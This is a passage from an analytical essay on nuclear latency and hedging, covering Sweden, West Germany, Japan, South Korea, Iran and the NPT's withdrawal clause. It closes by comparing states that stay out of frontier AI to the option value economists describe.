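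The governing Social Democrats were badly split. Foreign minister Östen Undén and the party's women's organisation opposed the bomb, while Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first leaned towards it. In 1958 the research institute offered the government a choice between a programme to build a weapon and one to study protection against nuclear attack. The government funded only protection, but defined it broadly enough for scientists to learn a good deal about weapon design, since planning a defence against a bomb requires knowing how it works. A party working group, with the young Olof Palme as its secretary, then recommended postponing the decision. Under the policy that became known as "freedom of action", Sweden would neither build the bomb nor renounce it, and would use research to keep both choices available.

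The reactor programme was part of the same policy. Sweden planned power reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water, partly to avoid depending on enriched fuel from abroad. Such reactors can also make plutonium well suited to weapons. But the United States required a promise of peaceful use in return for its help with nuclear technology, and the power companies preferred reactors that burned enriched uranium. In 1970 the government abandoned Marviken, its largest heavy-water reactor, before it ever ran. The armed forces also realised that money for bombs would probably come out of the budget for aircraft.

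Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the last of its weapons research by 1972. In 2012 it sent the United States about three kilograms of separated plutonium from that period, less than half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

According to Switzer, Narang thinks ambivalence stopped the Swedes, rather than technical problems or foreign interference. The trouble with the reactors suggests that those also contributed. The timing matters more for the argument about exit options. Freedom of action let a divided party avoid a decision for about ten years, while enthusiasm for the bomb faded. When Sweden signed, few of its leaders still wanted the option it was giving up. The hedge made renunciation easier, but mostly by delaying the decision, and Sweden did not insist on keeping a way back.

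### West Germany and Japan in the 1960s and 1970s

In 1954, West Germany promised not to manufacture nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO. The promise did not rule out making them elsewhere or with partners. In 1957 and 1958, defence minister Franz Josef Strauss negotiated a joint project with France and Italy, which Charles de Gaulle ended after returning to power. West Germany then hoped for a NATO nuclear force under shared control, but allies lost interest in it in the mid-1960s.

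The West German cabinet was divided over the NPT. Strauss, by then finance minister, fought it, while foreign minister Willy Brandt favoured signing. Ministers worried that the treaty might outlast American protection, that inspectors would expose industrial secrets to competitors, and that suppliers would use the treaty to hold back German enrichment and reprocessing. Few of them were proposing a national bomb. Brandt signed in November 1969, soon after becoming chancellor. West Germany gained most of its latent capacity around the time it renounced the weapon. In March 1970 it agreed with Britain and the Netherlands to build centrifuge plants together, and in 1971 a pilot reprocessing plant opened at Karlsruhe.

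Whitlark and Mehta say West Germany used its latency to bargain hard with Washington, and Switzer reports Narang's similar view that it pressed the United States into lending it nuclear weapons under American control. The dates only partly fit this account. The United States was stationing nuclear weapons in West Germany by the mid-1950s, when the country had done only laboratory work on enrichment. Its industrial strength and front-line position probably mattered more then than any nuclear plant.

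China's first nuclear test, in October 1964, prompted Japan's leaders to consider nuclear weapons. That December Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if other countries had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense for Japan to have them too. A few weeks later President Lyndon Johnson assured Sato that American protection covered Japan. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, a government intelligence office commissioned a secret study from a group of scholars, who concluded that Japan could make a bomb from the plutonium in its power reactors, but that doing so would isolate it diplomatically and leave its crowded cities as vulnerable as before.

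In 1969, Japanese foreign ministry planners described a policy very close to Levite's definition of hedging. Japan would not have nuclear weapons for the time being, but whether or not it joined the NPT, it would keep the economic and technical potential to make them and would let nobody interfere with that. That February, Japanese and West German foreign ministry officials met in Japan. According to the German record, the Japanese said that circumstances might one day oblige Japan to go nuclear. Japan signed the treaty in 1970 and ratified it in 1976.

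The 1969 paper is the strongest documentary support for premise 2, that the capacity to reverse the choice mattered to states accepting a lower status. It discussed treaty membership together with the weapons option, with the aim of having both. However, it was a planning paper, not a cabinet decision, and Sato's talks with Johnson suggest that the American guarantee mattered more than the weapons option to Sato, who had to decide.

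Japanese politicians have kept raising the idea since. Shaw notes that Satoshi Morimoto, while defence minister, called the civilian nuclear programme a "latent deterrent". According to Narang, whenever the region has become more dangerous for Japan, its leaders have hinted at building nuclear weapons, and the United States has responded by reaffirming its protection.

### South Korea now

South Korea has 26 power reactors and exports reactors, but its early-1970s nuclear agreement with the United States bars it from enriching without American approval. In the mid-1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France, but gave up under American pressure. Specialists disagree about why it wanted the plant. Fuhrmann's opening chapter, *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, describes the plant as strictly civilian, whereas Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, thinks South Korea sought plutonium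 to stop the United States from withdrawing its troops.

Interest in a South Korean bomb has since become respectable. In a 2022 Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, 71% of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build them if the North Korean threat grew. Three months later the United States created a joint group to consult on nuclear planning, and South Korea repeated its commitment to the NPT. This looks like an insurance hedge. Yet South Korea could not make fissile material, so its leverage must have come from something else, perhaps its evident industrial ability or American alarm about the polls.

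South Korea's present government is asking for civilian rights. *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case for South Korean Uranium Enrichment* (Kim, 2026) reports that South Korea sought but did not get advance American consent to enrich and reprocess when the two countries negotiated their current agreement of 2015. In October 2025 President Trump approved a South Korean programme of nuclear-powered submarines, which will need enriched fuel. The two governments then agreed to cooperate on obtaining the fuel, and in June 2026 their officials resumed talks on civilian nuclear cooperation, including enrichment.

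On 22 July 2026 the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that left open the possibility of enrichment on Saudi soil, depending on a two-year joint study. *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026), an editorial in *The Korea Times*, compares this with the treatment of South Korea. South Korea accepted the IAEA's stricter inspection rules in 2004, and Saudi Arabia still has not. The editorial calls for South Korea to be allowed, like Japan, to enrich under safeguards without case-by-case American approval. It argues on grounds of fairness and fuel supply, and stresses that President Lee Jae Myung has rejected a national arsenal as irresponsible.

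The Saudi agreement is a shaky precedent. The day after the signing, Trump said it would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel. Members of Congress objected that it could start an arms race. According to the newspaper, the plan was also for American companies to build the plant, and a plant that foreigners build and perhaps run gives its host much less of an exit option than Japan's national industry does. Even if the agreement survives, South Korea would be asking for more than Saudi Arabia got.

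In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000 and separated a little plutonium in the early 1980s, without declaring either. The editorial doesn't mention this. Kim advises Seoul to offer extra inspections and to expect resistance from Washington anyway.

In September 2026 South Korea still had neither an enrichment plant nor American consent to build one. That month its nuclear power company signed a letter of intent on long-term enrichment cooperation with the French company Orano (World Nuclear News, *Orano, KHNP expand cooperation in uranium enrichment*, 2026). The Korean company has owned 2.5% of Orano's enrichment plant in France since 2009. Shares in foreign plants can secure fuel for power stations, and might be enough if that were the only aim. A plant at home would also keep a weapons option open, but South Korea has ordinary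 reasons for wanting the technology, including submarine fuel, exports and storage pools that are filling up with used fuel. An outsider can't tell from the request alone how much each reason matters.

### Whether latency pays

Research on the benefits of latency covers few states. Sverre Lodgaard, reviewing Fuhrmann's book, notes that among the countries that never built weapons, 13 could make only laboratory quantities of material and 10 could make enough for a bomb.

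Fuhrmann describes three ways in which a state might deter an attacker without having a bomb. It can threaten to build one if attacked, or to build one and then use it. It can also be so close to a weapon that an enemy can't be sure it doesn't already have one. A Yugoslav general made the first kind of threat in 1977, warning that whether his country started making an atomic bomb "depends least of all on Yugoslavia." For such a threat to work, Fuhrmann argues, the state must be able to produce fissile material, the stakes must be high, and other countries must believe that it will stay non-nuclear if they leave it alone. If they think it will build the bomb anyway, they have nothing to gain by holding back. In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (2026), Fuhrmann judges that Germany, the Netherlands and Japan meet these conditions best.

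The main test Fuhrmann has presented covers pairs of rival states from 1946 to 2010. It uses their votes at the United Nations to measure how alike their foreign policies were before and after one of them acquired enrichment or reprocessing. It matches newly latent states with comparable cases and compares how the two groups changed, a technique called difference-in-differences. The rivals' positions became 8–12% more alike when the latent state showed restraint, an effect that lasted at least six years, and 10–32% less alike when it was racing for a bomb.

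Restrained latent states also had fewer international crises, and latent American allies eventually received more American troops. States racing for a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack. But UN votes are an indirect measure of influence, and voting with a rival doesn't show that a state can deter its army. Fuhrmann treats the statistics as secondary to the book's case studies, ten of which examine whether leaders believed that latency worked. Many did, which helps explain why they might hedge but doesn't establish that latency worked.

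Volpe asks whether latency helps a state extract concessions. The state has to convince others both that it will build the bomb if refused and that it will stop if satisfied. Too little capacity makes the threat empty, while too much makes the promise hard to believe. Volpe finds a "sweet spot" in between, which corresponds to the ability to produce fissile material. Volpe tests this on South Korea, Japan and North Korea in the 2017 article. The 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, compares cases that include Japan and West Germany, according to New Books Network's summary. In Volpe's account, Japan used its unrestricted civilian programme to press for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had occupied since 1945. Case studies can trace how officials reasoned, which statistics can't, but they don't rule out other causes. Japan's security treaty with the United States came up for renewal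 in 1970 amid large protests, so Washington had good reason to settle the Okinawa question regardless of Japan's nuclear capacity.

*The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (Mehta and Whitlark, 2017) reports the most pessimistic result. Mehta and Whitlark compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and found that latency invites coercion but does not deter. They expected latency to do Iran more harm than good. Their result conflicts with Fuhrmann and Tkach's finding that latent states were less likely to be the target of militarised disputes.

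Fuhrmann's distinction between restraint and racing might explain some of the conflict. Suppose that, on voting, restrained states gained 10% and the rest lost 21%, the midpoints of the two ranges. If a third of latent states were racing, the gains and losses would roughly cancel, and if half were, the average effect would be negative. A study that pooled the two groups could then find no benefit even though restrained states had one. This is only an illustration, because Mehta and Whitlark studied different outcomes.

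Volpe and Fuhrmann also disagree about whether a state very close to a weapon can give believable reassurances. Volpe thinks it cannot. Fuhrmann replies that it can still ratify treaties, accept inspections and avoid work on explosives. Japan is evidence for Fuhrmann's view, since it holds tonnes of separated plutonium and few foreign governments expect it to build a bomb. But an American security guarantee makes Japan's restraint easier to believe, and a state without a protector may not be able to reassure others as well.

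States don't acquire latency at random, which complicates all of these studies. Threatened states are more likely to seek it, and they would have had more disputes and sanctions anyway, so a simple comparison makes latency look harmful. Alliances and wealth also predict latency, and both may protect a state, which makes latency look useful. The bias could therefore run in either direction.

Fuhrmann's method removes differences that stay constant, such as a permanently hostile neighbour, but it assumes that without latency, latent states would have changed in the same way as the comparison states. That assumption fails if a government builds a plant because it expects its situation to get worse. The finding about troops is especially open to this objection, since a growing threat could lead an ally to build a plant and the United States to send soldiers. A state may also show restraint because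 its relations with its rivals are already improving. On balance, the evidence suggests that a restrained hedge brings some diplomatic benefit, particularly with an ally, but it is much weaker on whether latency prevents attacks. Fuhrmann accepts that latency would help against a sudden invasion meant to topple a government only if the state were within days of a bomb.

### What a hedge costs to hold

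The financial cost depends heavily on the technology. Enrichment can pay for itself. Urenco, which grew out of the 1970 agreement between Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, sells enrichment services to power companies around the world. Reprocessing is far more expensive, and Japan's unfinished plant at Rokkasho has an estimated lifetime cost of about ¥15 trillion ($100 billion). Japanese electricity customers are paying for most of it, so the hedge hardly appears in the defence budget. Fuhrmann argues that the expense helps the hedge work, because a state that didn't care about its nuclear options would be unlikely to pay for them.

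Suspicion also harms a hedger, and the hedger can't fully control how much it attracts. Fuhrmann points out that officials within a single government can read the same foreign programme differently, as Israeli officials have done with Iran's. A hedger that wants its enemies to notice its capacity will also alarm its neighbours. China regularly complains about Japan's plutonium, and in 2018 Japan promised not to let the stock grow. Whitlark and Mehta list the tools the United States has used against secret weapons programmes: sanctions, diplomatic pressure, cyberattacks, sabotage and the threat or use of force. An open programme under inspection avoids the worst of these, which is a large part of its appeal.

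A hedger finds pressure from allies harder to resist because it depends on them for protection. In 1975 the American ambassador in Seoul, Richard Sneider, wanted to warn South Korea that buying a French reprocessing plant would put at risk the "whole range of security and political relationships" between the two countries. South Korea cancelled the purchase the next year. But when the Carter administration tried in 1977 to stop Japan opening a reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan negotiated permission to go ahead, and in 1988 it won an agreement that gave advance American consent to reprocessing for thirty years. Since 2018 either government has been able to end that agreement with six months' notice.

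## Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in law and in practice

A latent state that belongs to the NPT cannot lawfully build a nuclear weapon until it has left the treaty. Article X sets the rules for leaving in a few lines, and lawyers still disagree about how much they restrict a member. In practice, allies and adversaries have restricted members far more than Article X has.

### What Article X requires

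A member may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. It must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are.

The drafters took most of this from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. That treaty's withdrawal clause required only three months' notice to the other parties (reproduced in Hansard, 1963). *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) identifies notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons as the NPT's two additions. Mohamed Shaker, the Egyptian diplomat who wrote the fullest account of the negotiations, thought they would discourage hasty withdrawal without weakening the right to withdraw.

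The words "if it decides" leave the judgement with the departing state. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council can review the reasons but cannot veto the withdrawal. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union, read the clause more strictly. In *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), they argue that the reasons must really concern the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the Council can judge them and act if the departure threatens peace. The difference matters less than it seems, because on either reading the Council can act only if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members uses its veto. A state with one firm supporter among the five therefore has little to fear from a legal challenge.

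American officials have not been consistent about what justifies leaving the treaty. In the 1960s they mainly cited violations by other members, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk also mentioned the dissolution of NATO and the outbreak of war. Neither is obviously related to the spread of nuclear weapons, though both worried the allies whose signatures Rusk wanted. By 2005, according to Bunn and Timerbaev, the United States held that members had a sovereign right to leave, apparently for any reason.

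The notice period is a bigger obstacle than it looks. Until it ends, inspectors keep their rights and the state is still barred from starting to make a weapon. Since the most advanced latent states might need only weeks or months to produce the material for a bomb, a government that leaves lawfully alerts its enemies and could easily double the time they have to respond.

### Twenty-five years instead of for ever

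The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted a treaty with no end date. West Germany and Italy resisted, and West Germany's view mattered especially. The Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* describes preventing a West German bomb as a key concern for governments in both East and West.

According to Nielsen and Simpson, West Germany and Italy hoped to keep open the possibility of a shared European nuclear force. They did not want to renounce nuclear weapons indefinitely, or to sign a permanent treaty that let the nuclear states keep their arsenals without promising to disarm. The drafters responded with a 25-year term, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The withdrawal clause was also vague enough for Bonn and Rome to suppose that the end of NATO would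 free them from the treaty.

Italy wanted withdrawal to be easier. In the summer of 1967 its government suggested that any member should be free to leave after the first review conference, five years into the treaty. Two of its three drafts required no reason for leaving. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records that the agency's Robert Kranich rejected the idea in a meeting with Rinaldo Petrignani of the Italian embassy. The Americans objected that it would in effect limit the treaty to five years, since members could prepare to build weapons while still inside it and leave at the first opportunity. Others would feel forced to prepare too, in case unfriendly neighbours were doing so.

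Petrignani thought inspections would prevent that. Kranich explained that they would not, because the treaty would ban making weapons but not preparing to make them. A ban on preparations would be impossible to negotiate or police, so members could have power reactors and stockpile plutonium. Petrignani replied that he finally understood the "eight months pregnant" argument.

This exchange is some evidence against the idea that latency made the treaty acceptable. American officials knew that members could come close to a bomb, but they saw this as a danger and used it to argue for making exit harder. Petrignani, the Italian diplomat who was asking for an easier exit, seems not to have considered latency at all. Italy wanted the legal freedom to leave, but he assumed that the treaty would take away the technical means to build a bomb. As an embassy official, he may not have known what people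 in Rome had in mind.

The following year, a State Department analyst warned that states could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" inside the treaty, then leave and quickly acquire a weapon, according to *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a National Security Archive collection of declassified American records. The analyst recommended that the United States maintain a presence around the world so that vulnerable countries would not feel pressed to build weapons.

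Other allies objected to the length of the commitment. West Germany's chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, had sought a much shorter term. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, told Rusk in April 1968 that he opposed giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years when nobody could know how the region would develop. Australian atomic energy officials told American visitors that they could build a weapon at very short notice and wanted to be able to.

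The argument over the fuel cycle was mostly about inspections. West Germany and Italy belonged to Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, which had its own inspectors and did not want the IAEA's in its plants. The final text lets states make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or together, which allowed Euratom's members to negotiate as a group. Japan insisted on treatment no worse than Euratom's and ratified the treaty only in 1976, after the IAEA had agreed. Commercial worries are enough to explain these demands, though the outcome would also have suited anyone in government who wanted a weapons option.

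The treaty's 25-year term ran out in 1995, and members met in New York from 17 April to 12 May to decide its future. They extended the treaty indefinitely (United Nations, 1995), without a vote, as part of what *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension* (Selezneva, 2025) calls a package deal, which included stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East. West Germany and Italy had won the fixed term, which meant the treaty might lapse without any member having to prove an emergency. After the extension, the only lawful way out was the "extraordinary events" clause.

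### Did the way back persuade anyone to join?

Premise 2, that the capacity to reverse the choice helped states accept a lower status, can't be true for most members. The treaty had 97 parties at the end of 1975 and 141 at the end of 1990 (*NPT Briefing Book 2019*, 2020), and few of them ever had that capacity.

The premise therefore has to rest on a small group of capable states, and some of those that cared most about the option refused to sign. Indira Gandhi told the Canadian high commissioner in 1967 that with China and Pakistan as neighbours, India had to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons. India could have joined the treaty and kept its reactors and plutonium plant, so Gandhi evidently thought that membership would not leave a good enough option. Pakistan would not sign without India. Brazil also stayed out, partly because it wanted to build nuclear explosives for civil engineering,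 which the treaty forbids.

Japan had a level of technology comparable to India's and the same Chinese neighbour, but unlike India it had an American security guarantee. This difference supports alliances as the explanation, as does much of what America's allies asked for. West German diplomats repeatedly sought assurances that the treaty would not disturb NATO's nuclear arrangements, under which German forces would have received American warheads in a war. When West Germany signed in 1969, it declared its understanding that NATO or an equivalent system would continue to protect it. Australian officials said they would not consider signing unless an ally could still station nuclear weapons in Australia.

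Security guarantees don't explain every case. Sweden had none and signed the treaty in 1968. Australia ratified it in 1973, after a Labor government that was less worried about regional threats came to power. Its alliance with the United States was much the same as in 1968, when Prime Minister John Gorton resisted the treaty. This fits the view of the political scientist Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, that leaders' domestic political survival may have shaped nuclear decisions more than international constraints did.

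The effects of American pressure and American protection are hard to separate, because the same government provided both. The drive for ratifications focused at first on American allies, above all West Germany and Japan. Kiesinger had serious objections to the treaty, but told advisers that West Germany should not stand in the way and should act as a "good ally". Pressure had less effect on India, which did not depend on the United States for its defence. The Canadian high commissioner warned Gandhi that India could lose Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign, but India still refused.

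Cost helped dissuade the Swedish armed forces from seeking nuclear weapons, but it was unlikely to be enough to prevent proliferation for long. According to the secret study behind Kennedy's 1963 warning, which Robichaud quotes in Asterisk, the cost of nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five, and many more countries might then acquire them. Pakistan and North Korea later built them despite being poor.

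The norm against acquiring the bomb was hardly established in 1968. Robichaud, who stresses this norm, compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. The norm grew as more states joined and whole regions declared themselves free of nuclear weapons, so it better explains why members stayed than why West Germany or Japan joined.

The surviving documents show what governments demanded much more clearly than why they demanded it. The National Security Archive's editors warn that their collection came from a fairly narrow search of State Department files and generally leaves out records from the White House and the agency that did much of the negotiating. Most of the records also show allies as American diplomats saw them. An ally had good reason to exaggerate its doubts to win concessions, and strong reason to hide an interest in weapons. No archive can show whether Japan or West Germany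 would have refused a treaty that banned enrichment and reprocessing, because nobody offered them one.

The legal exit clearly mattered to a few capable allies, since Washington and Moscow accepted a shorter treaty term to win over West Germany and Italy. But those allies mostly imagined using the exit if NATO collapsed. The evidence that they also valued technical capacity as a way back is much weaker, and the best of it is the Japanese planning paper of 1969. Premise 2 describes at best a secondary reason why some states joined. The main reason seems to have been protection by an ally for Japan and West Germany, and domestic politics for Sweden and Australia.

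### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It joined in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. They found evidence that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it was leaving.

North Korea justified leaving by citing Team Spirit, a joint exercise by American and South Korean forces, and the alleged bias of the IAEA's inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev reject both reasons. Such exercises had taken place many times before, and the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Even if the inspectors were biased, that would hardly have threatened the country's supreme interests. But China would not agree to a Security Council order that North Korea stay, so the Council only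 called on it to admit the inspectors.

North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal in June 1993, after talks with the United States and one day before the notice would have taken effect. A year later the two countries came close to war over North Korea's plutonium. Defence secretary William Perry was presenting the case for military action to President Clinton when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, would negotiate. (Bunn and Timerbaev date this call to 1993, but Carter visited in June 1994.) The resulting Agreed Framework froze North Korea's plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

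The agreement broke down in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that 89 days of the notice period had already passed in 1993 and only one remained. Bunn and Timerbaev doubt that a state can resume a notice period after a ten-year interruption. Even if it can, North Korea would have been relying on its 1993 reasons, which were poor then and worse ten years later.

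The treaty's members never settled whether North Korea's withdrawal was legally valid. After the country's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract the withdrawal, which it has not done. At some later treaty meetings, the chair held on to North Korea's nameplate instead of deciding whether to display it.

The legal argument made little practical difference. North Korea got out because China protected it in the Security Council and because it could shell Seoul from its side of the border, which made attacking it very dangerous. It also already had about 8,000 used fuel rods containing plutonium, which it began to reprocess within months. Even so, it took nearly four years to carry out a nuclear test, and it has been under UN sanctions ever since. Its case suggests that a member can leave the treaty, but needs a lot in place beforehand.

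### South Korea and Taiwan: pressure from a protector

South Korea and Taiwan gave up promising nuclear work because the United States told them to, and the treaty had little to do with it. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, who feared that the other would follow, set up a secret weapons programme while also trying to buy a French reprocessing plant. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 while still trying to buy the plant. Article IV of the treaty allowed reprocessing, and the French plant would have been subject to inspection.

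The United States warned South Korea about their alliance and held up loans for a power reactor that South Korea wanted, and President Park Chung-hee cancelled the reprocessing plant in early 1976. Some weapons-related research continued until after Park's assassination in 1979, when Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power and needed American recognition, ended it.

Taiwan began its programme after China's first test in 1964. It ratified the NPT in 1970, bought a Canadian research reactor of the kind that had made plutonium for India, and built a small reprocessing laboratory. In 1976 the United States got Taiwan to promise not to reprocess fuel, and the next year it demanded that Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwan later resumed the work in secret. The deputy director of its nuclear research institute, Chang Hsien-yi, was reporting to the CIA, which helped him leave for the United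 States in January 1988. Within months American officials had made Taiwan shut the reactor and dismantle the new reprocessing equipment.

Neither country could realistically refuse. Taiwan had lost its UN seat in 1971 and had nobody but the United States to defend it against China. The threat that made a bomb attractive to both countries also made them too dependent on the United States to build one. Japan got American permission to reprocess, partly because Washington trusted it more and partly because its plant was almost finished.

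### South Africa and Libya: giving up the programme

South Africa built its nuclear weapons outside the treaty. It had completed six and started a seventh when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and decided to end the programme. The Cold War was ending, Cuban troops were leaving Angola, and the bombs made it harder to end South Africa's isolation. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want to hand the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress. Engineers took the weapons apart and destroyed most of the design documents. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991, and de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993.

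South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, roughly 220 kg by published estimates, under IAEA inspection, and its governments have turned down American requests to give it up. Judged by material alone, it may be closer to a bomb than almost any other non-nuclear state. But it closed the plant that made the uranium and, as in Sweden, its weapons designers have retired or died.

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 and broke it by buying centrifuge parts and a warhead design from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003 American and British officials intercepted a ship carrying thousands of parts. That December Muammar Gaddafi renounced the programme, and the next month American aircraft flew the most sensitive equipment to Tennessee. Libya had never built a working enrichment plant, so it gave up a possible future capability more than an existing one. In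 return, sanctions ended and its relations with the West improved.

In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Gaddafi, who was killed. North Korea's foreign ministry said at the time that Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country defenceless. It is far from clear that Gaddafi would have had a bomb by then without the deal, or that a bomb would have stopped the rebellion. But other governments could still conclude that giving up a nuclear programme is dangerous, even if they don't fully accept North Korea's account.

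### Iran: bombed inside the treaty

Iran has been a member of the treaty since 1970 and has never given notice of withdrawal. By June 2025 it was closer to a weapon than any other non-nuclear member under suspicion. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). This contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, and almost all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade was already done.

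That same day Israel began a twelve-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran had declared a fourth plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing, and inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June. The IAEA still does not know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026.

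Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. It has not said what happened to its uranium enriched to 60%, and the IAEA cannot establish how much is left or where it is. Inspectors have recently visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It also affirmed its "firm commitment" to resume its obligations when conditions allowed.

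Pressure to leave the treaty grew that autumn. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council. On 20 September members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill, according to Iran's state broadcaster Press TV (*Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). The bill's sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that membership now brought Iran nothing but harm.

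Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, answered that Iran would not leave, because senior officials had directed otherwise. The Egyptian news site Veto's report on the bill (2026) also quotes his view that Iran should withdraw only once it has a weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could harm the country. This is a sound reading of Article X for a state its enemies already watch, because three months' notice without a weapon would give them a reason and the time to attack.

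Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had made no decision on leaving the treaty (Sputnik, *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit*, 2026). By 1 November he was linking withdrawal to any new attack, the Russian outlet reported in *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving and to build the necessary deterrent, according to Diao and Shadati (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

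On 23 November the chair of the national security committee in Iran's parliament, Ebrahim Azizi, said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the leadership decided to leave, the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) reported. So in late November Iran was still a member, and the bills were ready but the leadership had not decided to use them. Melnikova (2026) writes in the Russian newspaper Izvestia that Russia and China oppose Iran's withdrawal, so Iran can't count on the kind of diplomatic protection China gave North Korea.

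Iran was attacked because of its latency, even though it was a member of the treaty, but the bombing did not necessarily end its option to build a weapon for good. It may still have the uranium and some centrifuges, and the uranium needs so little further enrichment that a small hidden plant might be enough. But Iran has now been attacked twice and has lost its main plants, and it would have to hide any weapons work from intelligence services that penetrated its programme deeply enough to find its scientists.

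### Who could have gone back

Allies under American protection, such as Japan and Germany, had the most usable capacity to build nuclear weapons and the least reason to do so. The option to leave the treaty was most useful to them if the American guarantee failed, and Rusk and the West Germans expected withdrawal to be acceptable in that case. While the guarantee lasted, leaving would have put both it and their electricity supply at risk. American nuclear agreements generally give the United States the right to demand its materials and equipment back if a partner ends its safeguards or tests a device, and Japan imports its uranium from countries that supply it only for peaceful use. Japan could still leave the treaty, but the consequences would be serious enough that it would do so only in a serious emergency.

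States under suspicion, such as Iraq, Syria and Iran, found the option to leave the treaty weakest when they most wanted it. North Korea is the exception, but few other states can threaten a rival's capital with artillery as it can threaten Seoul. A state that another power already suspects would have to finish a weapon before giving notice of withdrawal, and so would break the treaty before leaving it.

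About 160 of the treaty's members have no fuel cycle. They have the same legal right as Japan to leave on three months' notice, but they would then have to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. That would probably take a decade or more, without help from the main nuclear exporters, who would stop supplying them. Premise 1 is therefore true of perhaps a dozen wealthy allies, doubtful for states whose rivals are willing to attack, and false for most members. If staying behind in AI is close to permanent, most countries that do so would be in about the same position as the NPT already put them in on nuclear weapons.

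## A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Japan's ability to build a nuclear weapon is valuable even if Japan never builds one, much as fire insurance is valuable to people whose houses never burn. Its value depends on how much Japan spends to keep the ability, how much more it would spend to build a weapon, and how long the ability lasts. Economists call this a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later in something like a factory or a dam rather than in shares. A state that stays out of frontier AI may also have such an option, but probably on worse terms.

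### Why waiting can be worth money

The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Their model, which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates, has a planner who decides in each of two periods whether to develop a piece of land. Nobody can undo development, and the planner learns only at the start of the second period what developed and untouched land are worth. A planner who leaves the land alone at first can choose again with better information, while one who develops it has chosen for both periods. If D and P are the second-period benefits of developing and preserving, and E means the average over possible futures, then

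Option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are known, and the second is the result of choosing now on the averages alone. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion. Fisher stresses that waiting has value only because the planner expects to learn something from it.

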